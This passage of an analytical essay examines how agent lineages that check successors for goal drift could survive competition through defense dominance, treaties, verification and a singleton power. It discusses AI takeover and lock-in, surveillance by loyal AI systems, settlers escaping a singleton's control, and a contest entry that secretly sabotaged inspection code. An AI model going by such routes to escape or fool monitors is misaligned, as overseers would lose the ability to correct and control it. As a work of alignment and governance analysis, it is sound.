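Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that space warfare favors defense, and their confidence surprises him. If they are wrong, he expects an arms race with the locusts. A small defensive force would not be enough, and the locusts could not be persuaded not to build weapons, because they like building them.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of defense dominance at perhaps 80%, though he said the dynamics were unclear. He estimated that ignoring locusts completely would therefore lose about 20% of the value of the future. He reasoned that distance makes attacks slow and resource-intensive, so whoever arrives first can protect a place with a small fraction of its resources. His main doubt was whether the most efficient large structures could dodge attacks quickly enough. If they couldn't, owners would have to give them up, and defense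 would take more resources than it appears to.

He treated vacuum decay as a separate problem. Space may be in an unstable state, and a sufficiently violent event might start a collapse that spreads at nearly the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that a civilization with the resources of a galaxy could trigger this deliberately at about 25%, while the commenter guessed about 40%. Triggering it gains no territory, so it wouldn't help indifferent lineages grow. But no defense would work against it, and a single lineage that wanted the collapse, or threatened to cause it, could leave everyone with nothing.

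Defense dominance also protects lineages whose goals have changed. Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that if a distant settlement becomes a terrible place, nobody can fight a just war to end it. Similarly, if the goals of one of a careful lineage's colonies drift, that colony can defend itself against its founders as easily as against anyone else. The lineage therefore has reason to check its probes more thoroughly before launch than it would if it could correct its mistakes later.

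### When defense has to win, and against what

The lineage also needs to have resources left when defense ends the competition. Suppose it loses 1% per generation relative to a rival that began with equal resources, and the stars are then divided in proportion to wealth. If the division comes after 69 generations, the lineage gets about a third of them. If it comes after 460, the lineage gets 1%. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible might be satisfied with 1% of the reachable universe, because that still contains an enormous amount of metal. But indifferent agents would have won nearly everything. And if the stars go to whoever reaches them first, the lineage might get much less than its share of wealth.

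A lineage that owns territory can still lose it if technology continues to improve. If an attacker with equal technology has to spend 100 times as much as the defender, and each new generation of technology doubles what a given amount of resources can do in war, the defender loses its advantage once it falls seven generations behind. If the rival's generations take 12 months and the careful lineage's take 13, as in the earlier example of repeated delays, this happens after about 91 years. The careful lineage has to reach technological maturity before then, or buy or copy its rival's weapons without copying the minds that designed them.

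The critic also pointed out that agents can spread through mimicry. A settlement can change its goals without losing a battle, for instance by adopting its neighbors' more productive designs, as culture B did in Critch's example. Carlsmith suggests that some values may be easier to persuade people of than others, which would favor those values however well a settlement guarded its territory.

Millidge leaves persuasion, espionage and hacking out of his analysis. He expects hacking to favor defenders in the long run, because cryptography has so far favored them heavily. For persuasion, he assumes a unified civilization whose constant error correction gives its parts little opportunity to diverge. This is reasonable for isolating the physics of war, but it assumes that goal preservation already works, and a careful lineage hoping that defense will end competition has not yet achieved that.

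A lineage could block messages as well as ships from entering its territory. It would then miss discoveries that might help it defend itself, so it could do this safely only after technology had matured. If it stays in contact, there is a small risk each century that outside influence changes a settlement's goals. This risk accumulates as the risk of drift between generations does, even without any fighting. To keep its territory serving its own goals, the lineage has to check what its neighbors send as carefully as it once checked its successors, for as long as those neighbors have anything new to send.

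## Ending competition by agreement or by a single power

Lineages that cannot rely on distance and strong defenses might still stop competing if they agree on common rules, or if one power becomes strong enough to impose rules on everyone. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists a world government, strong coordination among many parties, and a strong defensive advantage as conditions that could keep competition from deciding the future. Without such conditions, competition can spread a way of life that almost nobody would have chosen, as happened with agriculture. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land supported more of them, so they tended to win fights over it, and farming spread across the world.

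### A rule that everyone must check

If a rule requires every lineage to spend 1% of its resources on checking each successor, the checks don't change any lineage's share, because in the replicator equation a share changes only when a lineage's growth rate differs from the average. The checks still use resources, so after 100 generations every lineage has 37% of what it would have had without the rule. If resources double with each generation, the whole population is then about one and a half generations behind, which is a small loss compared with the careful lineage's gradual disappearance.

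An indifferent agent has no goal to check its successors for, so the rule has to define a check. It could require a minimum wait before a new design starts work, like the 60 to 90 days that Amodei would like every leading AI developer to accept. Such a wait is easy to define, and because it is equally long for everyone, it removes the indifferent lineage's lead in time. But that lineage can let the wait pass without testing anything, so it still avoids using the other resources that testing requires.

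In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) suggests a more demanding law for settlers leaving for other stars. They must have a basic desire to obey certain laws, including one that requires them to ensure their descendants have the same desire. An indifferent agent under this law has to preserve at least one goal, obedience, through every generation, and may need nearly the same tools as a careful agent to do so. If verifying obedience takes 0.9% of resources per generation, and verifying both obedience and a love of paperclips takes 1%, the careful lineage's disadvantage shrinks to about 0.1% per generation. After 1,000 generations, the careful lineage is still about 0.36 times the size of its rival, whereas without the law it would have practically vanished.

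### What the rule needs

The rule is easier to maintain with few parties. If each party independently has a 99% chance of complying, the chance that all comply is 95% with five parties but only 0.7% with 500. Today's AI competition has few parties. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes one barely controlled race among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers. He still sees little sign of an arms control agreement, so having few parties is evidently not enough to produce one.

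Each party also has to be able to check whether the others comply. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that the political feasibility of an agreement between states can depend on this. But an inspector who confirms that a lineage has tested its successor may also learn how the successor works. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on this trade-off in ordinary arms control, where the openness that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses the other side can exploit. The trade-off is especially severe for competing lineages because they compete through their designs.

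Assadi suggests that cryptography might help. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a lineage could perhaps prove that it had run a test without showing its design. But inspection software can itself be used to cheat. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote innocent-looking code for a device that compares an object with a known nuclear weapon and reports only whether they match. The winning program secretly changed how much data the device analyzed, so an object with very little nuclear material passed as a weapon. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

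Monitoring can also be very simple. Assadi cites Elinor Ostrom's account of the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s divided their waters into numbered locations, drew lots for them and moved to the next location each day. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves. Presumably this was easy because anyone who took the wrong spot would meet the person whose turn it was. A lineage that skips a test on its own computers would not be discovered this way.

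Finally, cheating has to cost more than it gains. If skipping a check gains a lineage g, inspectors catch it with probability p, and the penalty is F, cheating does not pay on average when

pF > g

If a lineage would gain 1% of its resources by breaking the agreement and inspectors catch one violation in five, the penalty has to exceed 5% of its resources to deter it. If inspectors catch one in 200, the penalty has to exceed 200%, which is more than the lineage owns. Assadi mentions a proposal for environmental treaties in which countries deposit large sums with a third party when they sign. Enforcers then don't have to collect a fine from an unwilling offender, but the deposit still has to be large enough to deter violations.

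No penalty deters a lineage that expects to become too strong to punish. If skipping a single check could decide the contest, the gain would be enormous and no one could enforce the penalty afterward. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, some arms control agreements rest partly on both sides accepting equality and mutual vulnerability, and a race for a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint. The analysis also raises the question of whether detection would come soon enough to be useful. Annual inspections would be nearly useless if a lineage could go through ten generations between them.

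### Whether great powers would bargain

Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) discussed calls to slow the development of programs that would design their own successors too quickly for people to supervise. In 2021, Shulman argued that a few governments could force such a slowdown. He was responding to Critch, who feared that competing companies and cultures would gradually stop checking in with AI systems.

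Shulman pointed out that a few powers control much of the world economy and even more of the AI and computing industries. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. AI systems that reliably served their users would warn these powers' leaders that an unregulated race could kill everyone, including them. He thought the great powers were few enough to bargain and strong enough to accept a large "tax" while staying ahead of smaller actors. He expected their motive to resemble the fear of nuclear war more than a general wish to limit climate change.

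How long a coalition could stay ahead depends on how much it spends on checks that outsiders skip. Suppose it starts with 90% of all resources and spends 10% of its own on checks each generation. The outsiders catch up after about 21 generations. If the coalition spends 1%, the outsiders need almost 220. Unless the competition ends first, the coalition has to use its lead to make outsiders run the checks too. Shulman acknowledged that the situation could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them.

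Critch asked whether Shulman meant that American and Chinese cultures would not enter a race to the bottom, and how confident he was. Critch himself estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology until humanity went extinct. He put the chance that a single power would take over the world at most at about 3%. Both estimates were much lower than he would have given three years earlier, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

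Shulman gave no percentage in reply. He conceded that the United States and China might "wreck the world by knowingly taking gargantuan risks" even with faithful AI advisers, though he thought they probably would not. He mainly argued that competition among companies could hardly lead to extinction unless AI systems badly failed to serve the people they worked for. He thought reasonably effective alignment with individual users would remove most of the risk.

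Another participant objected that leaders might trust AI systems that were excellent at many things but poor at bargaining, and drift into a war that everyone had tried in good faith to avoid. Shulman replied that systems powerful enough to be given that much control should at least be able to forecast the danger. This is plausible for very capable systems, but the leaders would also have to know whether the forecasts were honest.

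Applied to lineages of agents, Shulman's argument depends on something still in doubt, the availability of faithful advisers. They are available only if someone already knows how to give a capable mind the right goals and confirm that it has them. A lineage that cannot verify its successors' goals would have the same problem with its negotiators. The great powers also share a reason to bargain, because they all fear extinction. Lineages have no such shared reason, because value drift concerns only those that care about preserving their goals.

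### Races that nobody wants

Carlsmith distinguishes races that every participant regrets from conflicts in which one side wants what the other is trying to prevent. Two states in an arms race would both be better off if they agreed to keep smaller arsenals and spend the money on other things, but they need a way to trust each other's promises. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will provide one. Conflicts with locusts are of the second kind. No agreement can stop locusts, so other agents have to prevent them from arising or keep them weak.

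Carlsmith distinguishes agents that care little about value drift from locusts. An indifferent agent does not regret skipping checks on whether its successors share its values, and a rule requiring those checks would remove its advantage over agents that already do them. But it wants power for its successors, so others can offer it something it values in return for accepting the rule.

Both sides can gain from such a deal when competition makes the careful lineage cut its checks short. Suppose the two lineages have equal resources, and the careful one keeps up by accepting a 1% chance of losing its goals in every generation. After 100 generations it still has half of all resources, but only a 37% chance of having kept its original goals, so on average about 18% of all resources serve those goals. Suppose it instead gives the indifferent lineage 60% of all resources, and in exchange that lineage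 waits while the careful one does full checks. The careful lineage then keeps 40% with its goals intact, and the indifferent lineage's share rises from 50% to 60%.

The careful lineage may have to concede more in practice. A patient indifferent agent that expects a recurring cost to ruin its rival might demand nearly everything, because it could get that by waiting. The careful lineage can bargain for better terms if it can preserve its goals with checks that use fewer resources, if war would damage both sides, or if the competition is likely to end soon. It should also prefer to make a single concession, since a concession in every generation would be another recurring cost.

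The agreement also has to hold after the indifferent agent is replaced by its next successor, which may want something quite different and have no wish to keep its maker's promises. The successor will still comply if it wants resources and the penalty is large enough, but the threat of losing resources will not deter a locust. An indifferent agent is therefore an unreliable partner unless the agreement requires it to verify that its successors will obey. Assadi also mentions that the parties could jointly build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement whatever the parties later want. The parties would then have to trust the bots, and the programming contest shows how hard it can be to find sabotage in a shared project.

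Locusts may gradually emerge even in a population that starts without them. Carlsmith describes a pressure toward valuing power for its own sake, because agents that do so may have an advantage over agents that want it for something else. A settlement that satisfies everyone today could therefore fail later, once selection has produced agents that no offer can satisfy.

### A power without rivals

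A single power could impose the rule on agents that refuse every offer. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) calls such a power a singleton and defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code that requires agents to favor others who follow it, provided that enough agents adopt and enforce the code. A sufficiently strong agreement among lineages is therefore also a singleton.

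Bostrom's argument for a singleton starts from the fear that competition will replace people with minds that do nothing but work, or that are not even conscious. The first of two remedies he considers is to prevent such minds from arising, but he rejects this as insufficient. Error correction cannot stop the drift in goals that comes with learning, and some of the original population may already prefer growth to everything else. Those people would multiply even if nobody's goals drifted.

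The other remedy is to change which agents succeed. Banning the most competitive kinds of mind would be crude, since they may also be very useful, so Bostrom prefers to tax them and subsidize the minds worth protecting. For goal preservation, this would mean taxing unchecked successors and spending the money on checks. If skipping a check saved a lineage 1% of its resources, a tax of slightly more than 1% would remove the advantage. Lineages could still use an unchecked design if it was worth the tax, but a dangerous successor could do far more harm than the tax would cover.

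A local power could apply these taxes within its own borders, but unless its policy also made it as productive as possible, selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level" as less protective powers outgrew it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton can control evolution, because it has no outside competitors that could outgrow it while it protects something inefficient.

In 2005 Bostrom thought that life originating on Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands to states and international institutions. Assadi observes that no state in that history ruled the whole world.

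#### Who would become the single power

Force could produce a singleton, but it might favor a lineage that skips checks. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two AI systems, the second of which starts some time after the first. The first becomes the only power if

attack time < lag + defense time

Suppose preparing an attack takes 30 days and preparing a defense takes 20. A defending lineage that starts five days after the attacker will be ready on day 25 and survive. If it first spends ten days checking its successor, it will be ready on day 35, five days after the attack is ready. Similarly, a careful lineage that starts first may use up its lead on checks.

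Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think several powers would be safer for humanity than one. If each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner has only a 10% chance of being friendly. With many powers, about a tenth would probably be friendly and could form alliances to protect people. Prolonged war could make a single power safer. A careful lineage would weigh a small chance of controlling everything against a more certain share that shrinks if competition continues.

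### An institution that can watch everyone

*AGI and Lock-in* examines whether a power that already dominates the world's economy and armed forces could remain in control. Loyal AI systems would do all the work this power needed to survive, so nobody could bring it down by refusing to cooperate. Because it could build far more loyal systems than there were people or disloyal systems, it could also watch everyone else.

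The paper's figures can be used to estimate the cost of constant AI surveillance. In 2022, renting eight advanced processors, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, using AI to watch eight billion people individually and constantly would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the size of the world economy. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After a thousandfold fall, the same surveillance would cost $0.7 trillion a year, less than 1% of a $100 trillion economy.

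People are easier to monitor than AI systems because the human population grows slowly and human intelligence hardly changes. Unaligned AI systems can multiply as fast as the systems that watch them, and a watcher may not understand what a more capable system is planning. The dominant institution might therefore have to keep the best AI for itself and prohibit anything better. This would remove much of the pressure on a careful lineage to redesign itself, but the lineage would also lose whatever a better design could have achieved.

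According to *AGI and Lock-in*, the institution would mainly have to control weapons of mass destruction, prevent rivals from building comparable strength and stop anyone from escaping its reach, so it might not need to watch everything. It would need to control ideas only if some arguments or technologies could make its own AI systems unstable, which the paper considers unlikely. The paper also notes that the institution could prevent revolutions and still let the population change the system by voting.

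### Competition inside a singleton

The critic who argued with Christiano about unchecked evolution doubts that a singleton would end competition. Its parts would still compete for resources and influence, and those that took reckless shortcuts might gain both from the others. For example, a department that skipped checks on its own AI systems could finish more work and get a larger budget.

This kind of selection can be slow enough for the singleton to correct. If a department starts with 1% of the singleton's resources and gains 1% per generation relative to the rest, it takes about 460 generations to reach half of the total. An audit after 50 generations would find it with 1.6%. With a gain of 10% per generation, however, it would hold more than half by then and might be able to dismiss the auditors. A singleton therefore has to watch most closely the areas where a new design offers the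 largest gains.

The critic also warns that a singleton that suppresses all internal competition may decay and eventually collapse. Bostrom acknowledges a similar danger. When one state among many stagnates, others may overtake it, its people may leave, or it may learn from more successful neighbors. A singleton has no neighbors to correct its mistakes. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could contain a variety of societies that try different ways of life. It would then have to learn from their differences without letting the most reckless one take over.

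#### Settlers who leave

A singleton could also lose control of settlers. The critic suspects that political power has become more centralized partly because everyone has been confined to Earth. If a group leaves at nearly the speed of light and pursuers follow a year later at the same speed, the group has a year at its destination to prepare. If defense is easy, a year may be enough for the group to become independent.

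The singleton therefore has to prevent unauthorized launches. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that escape would probably stop being dangerous once the institution's own settlers controlled all accessible resources. But those settlers have to remain loyal at distances too great for any government to supervise them.

Bostrom's answer is the law that every settler must verify that its descendants will obey. He adds that the required standard should rise as technology improves, so that the probability of defection approaches zero. That probability would have to fall quickly. If the chance of defection in generation k is 1%/k, the sum over all generations grows without limit, so someone will almost certainly defect eventually. If the chance is 1%/k², the sum is only about 1.6%. This assumes a single chain of colonies. If the number of colonies doubles with every generation, the chance for each new colony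 has to more than halve each time to keep the total finite.

A singleton could postpone settling space until it was able to meet this standard. It would lose some of the resources it could have used in the meantime, but it would have no rivals to claim the stars while it waited.

### Paying for enforcement

An agreement and a singleton both remove the competitive disadvantage of checking successors, but both require resources for enforcement in every generation. Somebody has to inspect new designs, punish violations and watch for escape. Under an agreement, this is sustainable only if the parties share the burden. Suppose enforcement takes 0.5% of the combined resources of five equally large lineages. If each contributes its share, none gains on the others. If one lineage contributes everything, it loses 2.5% of its own resources per generation, more than the 1% it would have lost by checking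 its successors without an agreement.

Each lineage would like the others to do the enforcing. Bostrom describes a similar free-rider problem in which a million people all want certain kinds of minds to survive, but each expects their own contribution to make no difference. An agreement therefore has to make lineages pay for inspectors as well as accept checks on their successors.

A singleton can devote much more to preserving its goals. If it uses 5% of its income on enforcement, it keeps the other 95%, and no rival gains on it. A competing lineage that gave up 5% of its resources in every generation would be down to 0.6% of its rival's size after 100 generations. Enforcement would again be a competitive disadvantage if the singleton met an outsider that did not devote resources to it. Asked about power-seeking alien civilizations, Carlsmith agreed that a civilization that had limited its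 own competitiveness could lose to them, although he guessed that there might be none within reach.

Enforcement might be needed only until technology matured and defense became strong enough to protect every lineage, though Assadi points out that even a world government lasting a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time that life on Earth has left. In the earlier example, a lineage reached maturity after 30 generations if it doubled its efficiency each time, and after 218 if it improved it by 10% each time. An agreement with a 1% chance of collapsing in each generation has a 74% chance of lasting 30 generations and an 11% chance of lasting 218.

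### Oppression and stagnation

Carlsmith compares some of these measures to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. To stop dangerous competitors from arising, a government might restrict reproduction, technology, settlement in space and the creation of certain minds. Carlsmith worries that people will support strong central control while imagining their favorite version of it, then get a totalitarian one. They might also get an incompetent monopoly that prevents anyone from doing better and ends exploration and learning.

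He is not certain that such control is possible. Selection can act on individuals, organizations and habits of thought at the same time, and a government would need extraordinary foresight to restrain the harmful kinds of selection without stopping the rest. Still, he thinks the best futures would probably require substantial limits on competition, at least from agents that value only growth and consumption. He accepts that such limits involve serious risks.

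A singleton that requires every new mind to share its basic goals would have to inspect what those minds want. It could use the same tools to suppress dissent, and it might mistake a better understanding of its goals for drift. If its own goals had already changed during the competition that brought it to power, it would preserve the changed version. No rival could then replace it, and it could take as long as it needed to check that its successors had the same changed goals.
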